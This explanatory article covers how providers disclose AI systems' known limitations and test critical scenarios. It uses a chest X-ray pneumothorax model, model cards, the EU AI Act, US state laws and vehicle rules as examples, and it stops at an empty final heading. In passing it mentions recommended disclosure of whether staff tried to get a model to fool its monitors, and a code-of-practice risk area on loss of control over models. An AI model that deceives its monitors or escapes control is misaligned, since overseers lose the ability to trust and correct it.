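# Disclosing Known Limitations and Critical-Scenario Tests of AI Systems

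## What is disclosed, by whom and to whom

Disclosing an AI system's known limitations means telling others where it performs badly and how it behaved in tests of the situations where failure is most likely or most harmful. The *provider*, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, makes the disclosure. The main recipient is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a city. *Auditors*, who are independent of the development team, check the provider's claims against evidence. Some of the material usually reaches the public too. The practice applies to conventional systems in medicine, public administration and driving, and to general-purpose models such as chatbots. Any of these systems can have a good average score and still fail badly on one kind of case.

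### A chest X-ray example

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is an emergency in which air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* cites American College of Radiology advice that radiologists should report it to clinicians within minutes. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

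Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist review the mistakes of a research model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 for patients with a chest drain but 0.77 for those without one. Most of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the model's good average score hid this gap. The model had probably learned to detect the drain as well as the disease. Detecting drains is of little help to doctors, because patients who have one have already been diagnosed, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

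*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that one commercial system did best on pneumothorax and fractures and worse on subtle or diffuse findings, and that its results varied between medical centres. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven performance in newer models that handle both images and text, with performance collapsing on particular findings.

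A *known limitation* is a condition under which the provider knows, or has good reason to expect, that the system performs worse than its headline figures. A *failure mode* is a specific, recurring way in which a system goes wrong. In the X-ray case, the condition is the absence of a drain and the failure mode is a missed pneumothorax. Pneumothorax detectors also have other failure modes. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists false alarms from rib edges, skin folds and chest tubes. A provider can know about a failure mode for some time without knowing what condition causes it.

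To find the condition, the provider has to split the test data. A *subgroup* is a part of the test data that shares a feature and whose results the provider reports separately from the average. The choice of feature matters a lot. Earlier researchers found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women. When *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer statistically significant. If a document had listed only the gap between the sexes, the difference would have been real, but the hospital would have looked for the wrong cause.

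*Operating conditions* are the users, inputs and surroundings for which a system is meant to work. In driving, engineers call them the operational design domain. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, a European guidance document, advises developers to write them down early because a system's use can drift from what its designers intended. Operating conditions also determine how serious a limitation is. A provider can exclude children from an X-ray tool's operating conditions and tell hospitals so, but it can hardly exclude untreated patients if the tool is meant to find them.

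*Reliability* is the ability to perform the intended function, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, defines it very similarly and distinguishes it from accuracy, which is closeness to the true values, and robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance as circumstances vary. The X-ray model, unchanged, might be reliable enough on a ward full of treated patients but unreliable in an emergency department.

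General-purpose models fit this definition less well because they have no single intended function. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, treats their reliability as following rules consistently across varied circumstances, including when a malicious user tries to get the model to break them. Its example is a personal-finance assistant, which could in theory give bad financial advice and could also design a virus on request. The provider has to consider a far wider range of conditions than the provider of an X-ray tool does.

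### Three senses of "critical"

A *critical scenario* is a test situation that the provider chooses because failure in it is likely, severe, or both. People use "critical" for cases that are hard for the system, harmful if it fails, or rare in ordinary data, often without saying which they mean.

Untreated pneumothorax is hard to detect and harmful to miss, and it made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax images in the test set. Rarity, difficulty and harm don't always occur together. In a separate set of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images showing surgical hardware made up only about 11% of the abnormal images but were easy for their model, which scored 0.98 on them, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease was common, at 43% of the abnormal images, but the model scored only 0.76 on it. The researchers doubted that this weakness mattered much clinically,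 because degenerative disease is seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

People confuse rare, harmful and difficult cases because they overlap. Serious disease tends to be less common than mild disease, and systems often do poorly on cases they have seen few examples of. But the overlap is too loose to rely on. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes the X-ray product qXR-PTX-PE as looking for "suspected critical findings". These are pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and a clinician will understand "critical" as urgent. If an engineer at another company reports a good result on "critical cases" but means rare ones, most of those cases could be as easy as the surgical hardware, and the hospital would take the result as reassurance about emergencies.

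Rarity also depends on where the data came from. An archive of hospital films can contain many images of people already under treatment, while an emergency department sees people before treatment. A case that is rare in the test set may therefore be common for the deployer. Rarity alone is a weak reason to call a scenario critical, but it still matters in practice because an ordinary test set will contain few rare cases, so somebody has to collect them.

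### From the development team to the auditor

Suppose that the provider of an X-ray triage tool, which alerts clinicians to urgent images, discovers the drain problem before release. At first, the finding is only a set of images the tool missed and a radiologist's remark that hardly any of them show a drain. To repair the system, the development team needs to know which images were missed, which version of the model was used, and what the threshold was for raising an alert.

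The finding then goes into the *technical documentation*, the full file that the provider keeps for authorities and assessors. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* summarises the file's purpose under the EU's AI Act as demonstrating compliance. An assessor wants to know how many patients without drains the provider tested, who labelled the drains, how uncertain the result is and what the provider did in response. The assessor also looks for the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the provider's safeguards. In the United States, the legal definition of triage software includes one such safeguard. Under the federal rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, the device may not remove cases from the reading queue. A missed pneumothorax therefore stays in the normal queue, and the residual risk is mainly delay, plus the chance that a clinician reads too much into the absence of an alert.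 Some providers set this reasoning out as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The *instructions for use* are the shorter document that the provider gives to deployers. A head of radiology, for example, has to decide whether to buy the tool, where to install it and what to tell the staff. Image numbers are of little use to her, but she needs to know that the tool misses more cases among untreated patients, roughly how many more, and that in an emergency department the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the condition. Both the US rule and the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 13*) require this kind of information.

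The public may get a *model card*, a short summary of what a model is for and how it performed, or a *system card*, a longer report on capabilities, tests, risks and limits that a provider publishes with a model or system. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues expected the readers of model cards to include policymakers, software developers, organisations considering a purchase, and affected people who want to understand a model or seek a remedy. A patient whose collapsed lung went unnoticed belongs to the last group. Detail is easily lost in these public documents. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), model cards may describe limitations in prose at the level of the whole system, which can reduce the drain problem to a remark that performance varies between patients.

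An auditor needs to trace a sentence in the card back to a test result, and from there to the images. This is possible only if the provider has kept records that link them. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a third party should be able to establish which version of a service was running at any past date and what data went into it. It also proposes that suppliers may add test results to the record but never remove them, which would stop a provider from quietly dropping a bad one. The auditor can then compare the documents. They can reasonably differ in length and vocabulary, and NIST recommends fitting information to the reader's role, but if the drain result appears in the technical file and is missing from the instructions, the omission is an audit finding.

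### Tested, inferred and never tested

At first nobody had results for patients without a drain, so the condition was *untested*. A clinician who knew how many of the images came from treated patients could have predicted a problem, which would then have been an *inferred* limitation. The limitation became *tested* once a radiologist had labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and the researchers had computed separate scores.

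Known limitations include those the provider found through testing and those it inferred. An untested condition is not a known limitation, because the provider has no evidence either way. The provider can therefore easily leave it out of the document, and readers tend to assume that the system passed.

The sample factsheet that Arnold and colleagues wrote for an invented fingerprint service shows how the categories can overlap. The supplier warns that results will be poorer for children and people with a history of manual labour, and extremely poor for images from a different type of sensor. It gives no test results to support these warnings. It checked fairness only on its employees and other office workers in the building, and noticed no systematic differences between groups. The warnings are candid and probably right, but a lock manufacturer who wants to sell to building sites cannot tell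 from them whether the service would reject one labourer in fifty or one in three.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They ask the provider to list the relevant factors, on which performance could foreseeably depend, and the evaluation factors, on which the provider reports results, and to explain any differences between the two lists. Their example card for a smile detector names gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. The evaluation covers only gender and age, because the public dataset had no labels for the rest. The card adds that other researchers had reported skin type as a source of disproportionate errors. A true but general statement that performance may vary with age, skin type and lighting would have hidden that, of the three, only age had reported results, and that there was a specific reason to worry about skin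 type.

Some results don't fit neatly into one category. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a template for industrial systems, suggests that providers disclose any reliance on simulated edge cases that have not yet occurred in practice. A provider can measure performance on simulated cases, but any claim about real use is partly inferred, because it assumes that real cases will resemble the simulated ones.

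A provider cannot list a condition as untested if nobody has thought of it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), for example, points to failures that depend on characteristics of the image signal that clinical logs do not record. The provider can still state which attributes it had available for splitting the data, so that readers at least know how far the search for failures went.

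### From warning labels to legal duties

Manufacturers described the limits of their products long before anyone did so for AI. Electronics makers, for example, ship components with datasheets that give operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test models, partly because new tools were making datasets available to people with little expertise in machine learning.

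Arnold and colleagues at IBM followed with factsheets in August 2018, modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier gives its own written assurance that a product meets a standard. They wanted each factsheet to cover the whole service delivered to the customer, since safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards that October. They based the section on unsuitable uses on warning labels for food and toys, and put the most emphasis on results for separate groups of people. They were responding to a series of failures discovered only after release, such as face analysis systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

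The proposals differ on whether people or software should fill in the form. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets automated, because they were meant to make a dataset's creators stop and think. Arnold and colleagues hoped that software would produce nearly the entire factsheet during development. Automation probably suits test results better than inferred limitations, which depend on somebody thinking about what could go wrong.

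All three were voluntary. Arnold and colleagues accepted "proprietary" as a valid answer to some questions. They expected competition to reward openness and thought outside certification might follow where the stakes were highest. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. This is a serious weakness when the writer is also selling the model.

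Legislators have since made part of the content compulsory for some systems. The EU did this through instructions for use, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes were already familiar from product-safety law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation.

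## What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed disclosure duties for high-risk systems. These are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, such as deciding on public benefits. The provider must report test results in both the instructions for use and the technical documentation, but it chooses the tests. Rules on general-purpose models, hospital software and automated driving differ from the Act in who reads the disclosure and how much of the testing they leave to the provider.

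### What the deployer receives

Article 13 governs the instructions for use. In the consolidated text that the European Commission published in July 2026, the provider must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics it used. The provider must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may change that level, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including predictable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

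The chest-drain problem would belong under both headings, because it lowers accuracy and puts untreated patients at risk. The two can be easier to distinguish in a public-sector system. Suppose a city uses AI to assess applications for financial aid, and the system reads handwritten forms badly. Handwriting is a circumstance that lowers accuracy. If the people who write by hand are mostly elderly, the city may also be refusing aid to elderly applicants more often than to others, and the instructions have to cover that risk too.

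The word "foreseeable" extends the duty beyond limitations the provider has tested. A provider that expects its fingerprint reader to work less well for manual labourers would have to warn about this even without test figures. But Article 13 does not require a provider to list the conditions it never tested.

The drafting is also slightly inconsistent. A provider must disclose circumstances that affect accuracy if they are "known and foreseeable", but circumstances that create risk if they are "known or foreseeable". Under a literal reading, a provider could leave out a drop in accuracy that it expects but has not confirmed. The difference is probably accidental, and the clause on risk would cover most cases that matter, but a reluctant provider could still use the wording to justify disclosing less.

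The Act requires providers to report results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". It does not define this phrase, so the provider first decides when it applies. If a group's results are much worse than the average, leaving them out would be hard to defend, because group membership is then itself a circumstance that changes the expected accuracy. Smaller gaps are more likely to go unreported.

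Article 15 repeats part of this duty and adds a performance standard. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a redline by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, and the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The Act sets no minimum figure. It leaves how to measure accuracy and robustness to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage.

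A provider cannot meet its obligations by disclosure alone. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider first to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and to give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be acceptable. An X-ray company that knows about the drain problem would therefore have to consider retraining the model before relying on a warning.

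### What only authorities see

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out its minimum contents. The documentation must cover the system's capabilities and performance limitations, its overall expected accuracy, its accuracy for the specific persons or groups it is intended to be used on, and foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. The provider must also include its testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics (including those for potentially discriminatory impacts), the test logs, and all test reports, which the responsible persons must date and sign.

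Dates and signatures matter because they show what the company knew and when. If a signed report from March gives a score of 0.77 for patients without a drain, and the instructions issued in June give only the average of 0.87 over all patients, an authority can show that the company knew about the lower score when it left it out. (These figures are illustrative, apart from the 0.77.) Annex IV also requires the provider to describe why its performance metrics suit the system, so a provider that relies on an average would have to justify that choice for a tool that hospitals use in emergencies.

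The file includes a copy of the instructions for use, so an official can compare the two accounts, but a deployer can't. In a non-binding guide to the documentation, the Spanish AI regulator AESIA (2025) treats the file as the provider's responsibility and expects deployers to see only parts of it, such as the instructions. In one of the guide's worked examples, a city runs a system that grants aid automatically. The city would not normally see the system's test reports, and neither would an applicant whom the city turns down. The city could ask for the reports in its purchase contract, but the Act gives it no right to them.

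The instructions must include results for specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV lists their accuracy in the technical file without that qualifier, although the whole annex applies only "as applicable" to the system. A provider can therefore record a modest accuracy gap between men and women in the file and decide to leave it out of the instructions.

The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the provider to write the file before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date, and make it available to the authorities for ten years. An authority must give reasons when it asks to see the file and must keep what it learns confidential. The file is also used in the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold.

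### Test results without a list of scenarios

Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to regulating critical scenarios. Before release, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. One such threshold might be that the tool misses no more than 5% of pneumothorax cases. Setting the threshold in advance stops a provider from choosing one after the test that the system already meets.

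A provider can still set a threshold for the wrong measure. For example, it could set 5% for all patients, pass easily on an archive full of people with drains, and never check the results for people without them. Several other provisions discourage this. Risk management must cover foreseeable misuse, and the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take into account the setting where deployers will use the system. An authority could reasonably argue that an emergency tool's test set fails this requirement if it includes few untreated patients.

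These provisions all describe what testing should achieve, but none specifies a situation the provider has to test. This makes sense because one law covers X-ray tools, recruitment software and systems that grant aid, and scenarios specific enough to be useful for one would be meaningless for the others. Legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail.

### One standard in force

A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that the European Commission requests from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities presume that a system meets the corresponding legal requirements if its provider follows the standard (a *presumption of conformity*). The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the areas for which it requested standards, including risk management, transparency towards users, accuracy and robustness.

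Work on the standards is very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, dates the request for them to May 2023 and the original deadline to April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, which the timeline gives as August 2025 and a Council of the EU document gives as August 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

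By late October 2026, one harmonised standard existed under the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. EN 18286 covers the quality management system, the set of written policies and procedures by which a company runs its development. Article 17 of the Act requires such a system to include procedures for examining, testing and validating the AI, and to set how often staff carry them out. Even exemplary procedures do not ensure that a company tests its AI on the right patients.

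The standards that would deal directly with limitations and tests were still drafts in July, when the Luxembourg standards body listed them in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). They include prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18229-2 on transparency, prEN 18283 on bias, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18281 on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. The last probably matters most for an X-ray tool. An international series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119) was also in development, and an international taxonomy of transparency information (ISO/IEC 12792) came out in 2025. Providers can use international standards as guidance, but following them gives no presumption of conformity with the Act unless Europe adopts and cites them.

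These committees may end up deciding what counts as an adequate test, so it matters who can follow their work. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The new dates and the exceptions

The missing standards are a main reason the duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the duties by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in products under EU safety legislation, to 2 August 2028. The city's aid system would belong to the first group and the X-ray tool, as a medical device, to the second.

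Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design triggers the full set of duties. The original Act made a partial exception for systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 even if their design stayed the same. A company that wants to fix the drain problem by redesigning the model could therefore take on duties that it would avoid by leaving the model alone. How often this happens will depend on what authorities accept as a significant change.

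The Commission may also reduce the duties themselves for medical devices and some other products. It has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit Articles 9 to 15 for those products. Overall protection must stay at the same level, but an X-ray AI provider can't yet be sure how much of Article 13 it must follow in addition to medical device law.

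Small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 staff, may supply the elements of Annex IV in a simplified manner, using a form that the Commission has to draw up. The bodies that assess systems must accept this form. The simplification covers only the technical file, so a small company's instructions for use must meet the same requirements as a large company's. This seems right, since a hospital needs the same warning whoever made the tool. But if the form condenses the test reports too far, an authority will find it harder to check what the warning is based on.

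### The argument over the delay

The European Union justifies the postponement in the regulation's recitals on the grounds that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. If the duties had begun in August 2026, providers would have had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, at higher cost, and authorities in different countries might have reached different answers. The EU also acknowledges in the recitals that the burden was heavier than expected.

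This argument is stronger for the accuracy figures under Article 15 than for known limitations. If every provider picks its own metric and its own way of building a test set, a hospital can't compare two products, and companies might have to redo expensive tests once a standard arrives. But a provider that has found that its tool misses untreated patients can write this down without a European standard, and the Act does not require it to do so during the delay.

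In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive, that the reform's changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that they mostly give the EU more time. On this view, the duties will be as hard to meet in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

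Both camps have reason to doubt that more time alone will help. If the standards on risk management and transparency arrive in 2027, providers will be able to work from them and the delay will look sensible. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice and the same arguments. The regulation sets no firmer deadline for the Commission's supporting measures than "in due time".

### General-purpose models

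The Omnibus did not change the start date for general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Article 53 requires providers to prepare documentation for the authorities and separate information for companies that build products on the model, such as a hospital supplier making a note-taking assistant. That information must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

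Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, have further duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code agree to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before release. The report describes the model and its expected use, explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble known limitations, but they concern the safety argument as a whole rather than the quality of the model's answers. The report must also describe the evaluations and their results, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can interpret the scores themselves.

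The code goes further than Article 9 on scenarios by requiring every signatory to examine four areas: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control over the model; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the provider chooses and develops scenarios of how the harm might come about. Providers publish a summary of the report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

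The European Parliament's researchers note that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance. Signing the code therefore does not bring the same legal protection. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. A developer of a frontier model, one of the largest models by training compute, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, including intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution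 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that gives poor medical advice in Spanish would not meet this definition. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

The large developers also report on models they use only in-house. Under the law, they send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, which are not shared with the public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. Two companies could therefore file summaries that an official cannot compare. They recommend that developers publish high-level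 or redacted summaries and give regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail, including whether staff had tried to get the model to fool its monitors.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Since amendments in early 2026, it closely follows California's law, and both require large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Neither law requires developers to list a model's ordinary limitations or to test particular scenarios.

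### Hospital software in the United States

American rules on decision support in electronic health records come closer to Article 13. A federal rule from the health department's office for health IT has applied to certified record software since 1 January 2025. If the developer supplies a predictive tool with the software, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, users must be able to look up 31 *source attributes*, or items of information about the tool. These attributes include known risks and limitations, tasks or populations for which the developer cautions against use, and measures of validity and fairness in test data.

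The American rule puts the information in the software, where a doctor can open it. Article 13 of the AI Act addresses the deployer as an organisation, so a warning may reach only the purchasing department. But the American rule covers only tools supplied by the developer of the health record software, so a hospital that buys a sepsis model elsewhere may not get this information. The rule also does not require any particular tests. For some attributes, such as validity on data from outside the developer's own sources, the developer can report that the information is not available, which at least shows the user what is missing.

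In December 2025 the same office proposed withdrawing these requirements as part of a deregulation package. If the withdrawal takes effect, a hospital would depend on what the vendor volunteers, its own contracts, and FDA rules where the tool counts as a medical device.

### Rules that require hard cases

Road vehicles belong to a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and vehicle legislation has to incorporate the Act's requirements instead. The Omnibus also moved machinery into this group. Vehicle law was using set tests to approve products long before the AI Act, and its rules on automated driving name critical scenarios, unlike the Act.

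UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance without the driver's constant attention. Its approval tests include another car cutting into the lane and a stationary obstacle that comes into view only when the car ahead moves aside. An annex on critical scenarios uses a model of a competent human driver to separate collisions the system should have prevented from unpreventable ones. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, is broader and less specific. The manufacturer must show the approval authority how the vehicle handles ordinary traffic, critical situations, its own failures and the limits of its operational design domain.

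Fixed test scenarios let the authority compare results across manufacturers. They work for cars because people largely agree on what a car should do when another cuts in front of it, whereas they don't agree on matters such as how an aid system should treat an applicant with an irregular income. Publishing the scenarios also encourages manufacturers to tune their systems to the listed cases, which is one reason the EU regulation combines tests with a review of the manufacturer's whole safety concept.

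Under *Statement 28* of Australia's government standard for AI, agencies must test a system's safety measures through failure testing, fault injection (deliberately introducing faults), and incorrect or harmful inputs. They must also test reliability over an extended period, with simulated edge cases and under extreme conditions. The statement only recommends attacks by a red team, a group that tries to break the system's security and privacy measures. The AI Act leaves the kinds of test that the statement requires to the provider's judgement. The statement's requirements could apply equally to an aid system and a chatbot. Agencies still decide which edge cases to simulate, and the statement does not require them to show the results to anyone outside.

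### The duties compared

In the fourth column, "yes" means that the rule itself requires tests of difficult or dangerous situations, even where the provider settles the details.

| Duty | Reader | Are limitations named? | Are critical scenarios required? | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15: instructions for use | Deployer | Yes | No, only test results and foreseeable circumstances | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
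| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Authorities and assessment bodies | Yes, with accuracy for specific groups | No, but all test reports, dated and signed | Same dates as for the instructions |
| AI Act, Article 53: information on general-purpose models | Companies building on the model; authorities | Yes | No | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice: Model Report (voluntary) | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Partly, as conditions under which the safety case fails | Yes, in four risk areas; provider writes the scenarios | Underlying duties as for Article 53 |
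| California, SB 53: transparency report | Public | Not as such; restrictions on use and catastrophic-risk results | No | 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 53: summaries on internal use | State authorities | No | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly public | Not as such; catastrophic-risk results | No | 1 January 2027 |
| US health-IT rule: source attributes | Users of the record software, such as doctors | Yes | No | 1 January 2025; withdrawal proposed in December 2025 |
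| UN Regulation No. 157: automated lane keeping | Approval authority | Yes, as operating conditions | Yes, with specific scenarios | January 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426: fully automated vehicles | Approval authority | Yes, as operating conditions | Yes, by type of situation | September 2022 |
| Australia, *Statement 28* | No outside reader | No | Yes, by type of test | No start date in the statement |

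## How providers find limitations and failure modes

Most disclosure rules cover limitations that a provider knows about or can foresee, and leave the provider to find them. Providers find some by thinking through what could go wrong before anyone runs a test. They find others by examining the system's errors, having experts or other AI models try to make it fail, and receiving reports from users and suppliers. Each method misses limitations that another would catch, so the length of a provider's list depends on how it searched as well as on how good the system is.

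### Hazard analysis before testing

*Failure mode and effects analysis* requires only a description of the system and of the work around it. A team lists every function or step, asks how each could fail, and notes the cause and effect of each failure. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and looks first for safeguards against the failures with the highest numbers.

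*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The tool uses a CT scan and a prescription to outline the treatment area and nearby organs and to plan the radiation treatment. Hospital staff are supposed to check the plan before treating anyone.

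In the highest-scoring row, staff skip this check because they assume the software has already checked everything, although its automated checks only flag possible errors for a person to review. An unsafe plan could then reach the patient. The team scored this failure 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 9 for detectability, which gives 8 × 5 × 9 = 360. An earlier study of the tool had treated any score above 125 as high risk. The researchers concluded that training should make clear who is responsible for reviewing plans.

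| Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip the quality check | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| Staff misunderstand the procedures or training | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 |

The team rated misunderstood training as more severe and more likely than a skipped check, but it ranks far lower because they expected somebody to notice it. Detectability scores are usually educated guesses, and a wrong one can rank a serious failure much too low.

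*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested detectability instead of guessing it. The researchers used a prototype of the same tool, in which staff type in the dose and the safety margin around the target. They produced plans for 20 prostate patients, entered wrong values for five of them, and asked five physicists to review all the plans as usual. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about correct ones. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct margins. The study is small and all the physicists came from one institution, but it is enough to show that having a physicist review every plan doesn't justify a low detectability score for margins. The developers are now adding default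 margins and a warning when a user changes them.

The method's structure can also cause it to miss failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that the method examines components and functions one at a time and does not start from the harmful outcome. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician follows. No single part appears to have failed, so a team checking the parts separately could easily miss the problem.

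Language models can also suggest failures that a team hasn't thought of. Nair's team used four of them, which produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that earlier studies of the tool had not listed. Only three of these had a risk priority number above 125. The models gave the 79 failures an average of 110, while the experts gave them 36. Both sets of scores are judgements, so comparing them doesn't establish which is closer to the real risk, but a provider that let a language model rank the failures would get a very different list of priorities.

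### Errors sorted by known attributes

Once a provider has test results, the easiest next step is to split them by attributes already in the data, such as age, sex, hospital or type of scanner. The provider needs test cases with known correct answers so that it can compute a score for each subgroup and compare it with the average. This method can't reveal a weakness connected to an attribute that nobody recorded.

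The chest-drain problem was a weakness of this kind. In a study first released in 2019 and published in conference proceedings in 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that another scientist had trained to reproduce a published system. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions but not for drains. The model's overall score for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure, and the problem went unnoticed until the radiologist read through the model's errors. The model scored only 0.77 on patients without drains, and 60% of its positive results for them were correct, compared with 90% for patients with drains.

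Reading through errors works only if the reader spots the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice one. An expert can instead list the clinically important subgroups in advance and label the test images by subgroup. One hip-fracture model found 98.1% of fractures overall, but this labeling showed that it found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone. The list can miss subgroups the expert doesn't know about, and a new treatment that looks different on an X-ray can make it out of date.

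### Automatic discovery of subgroups

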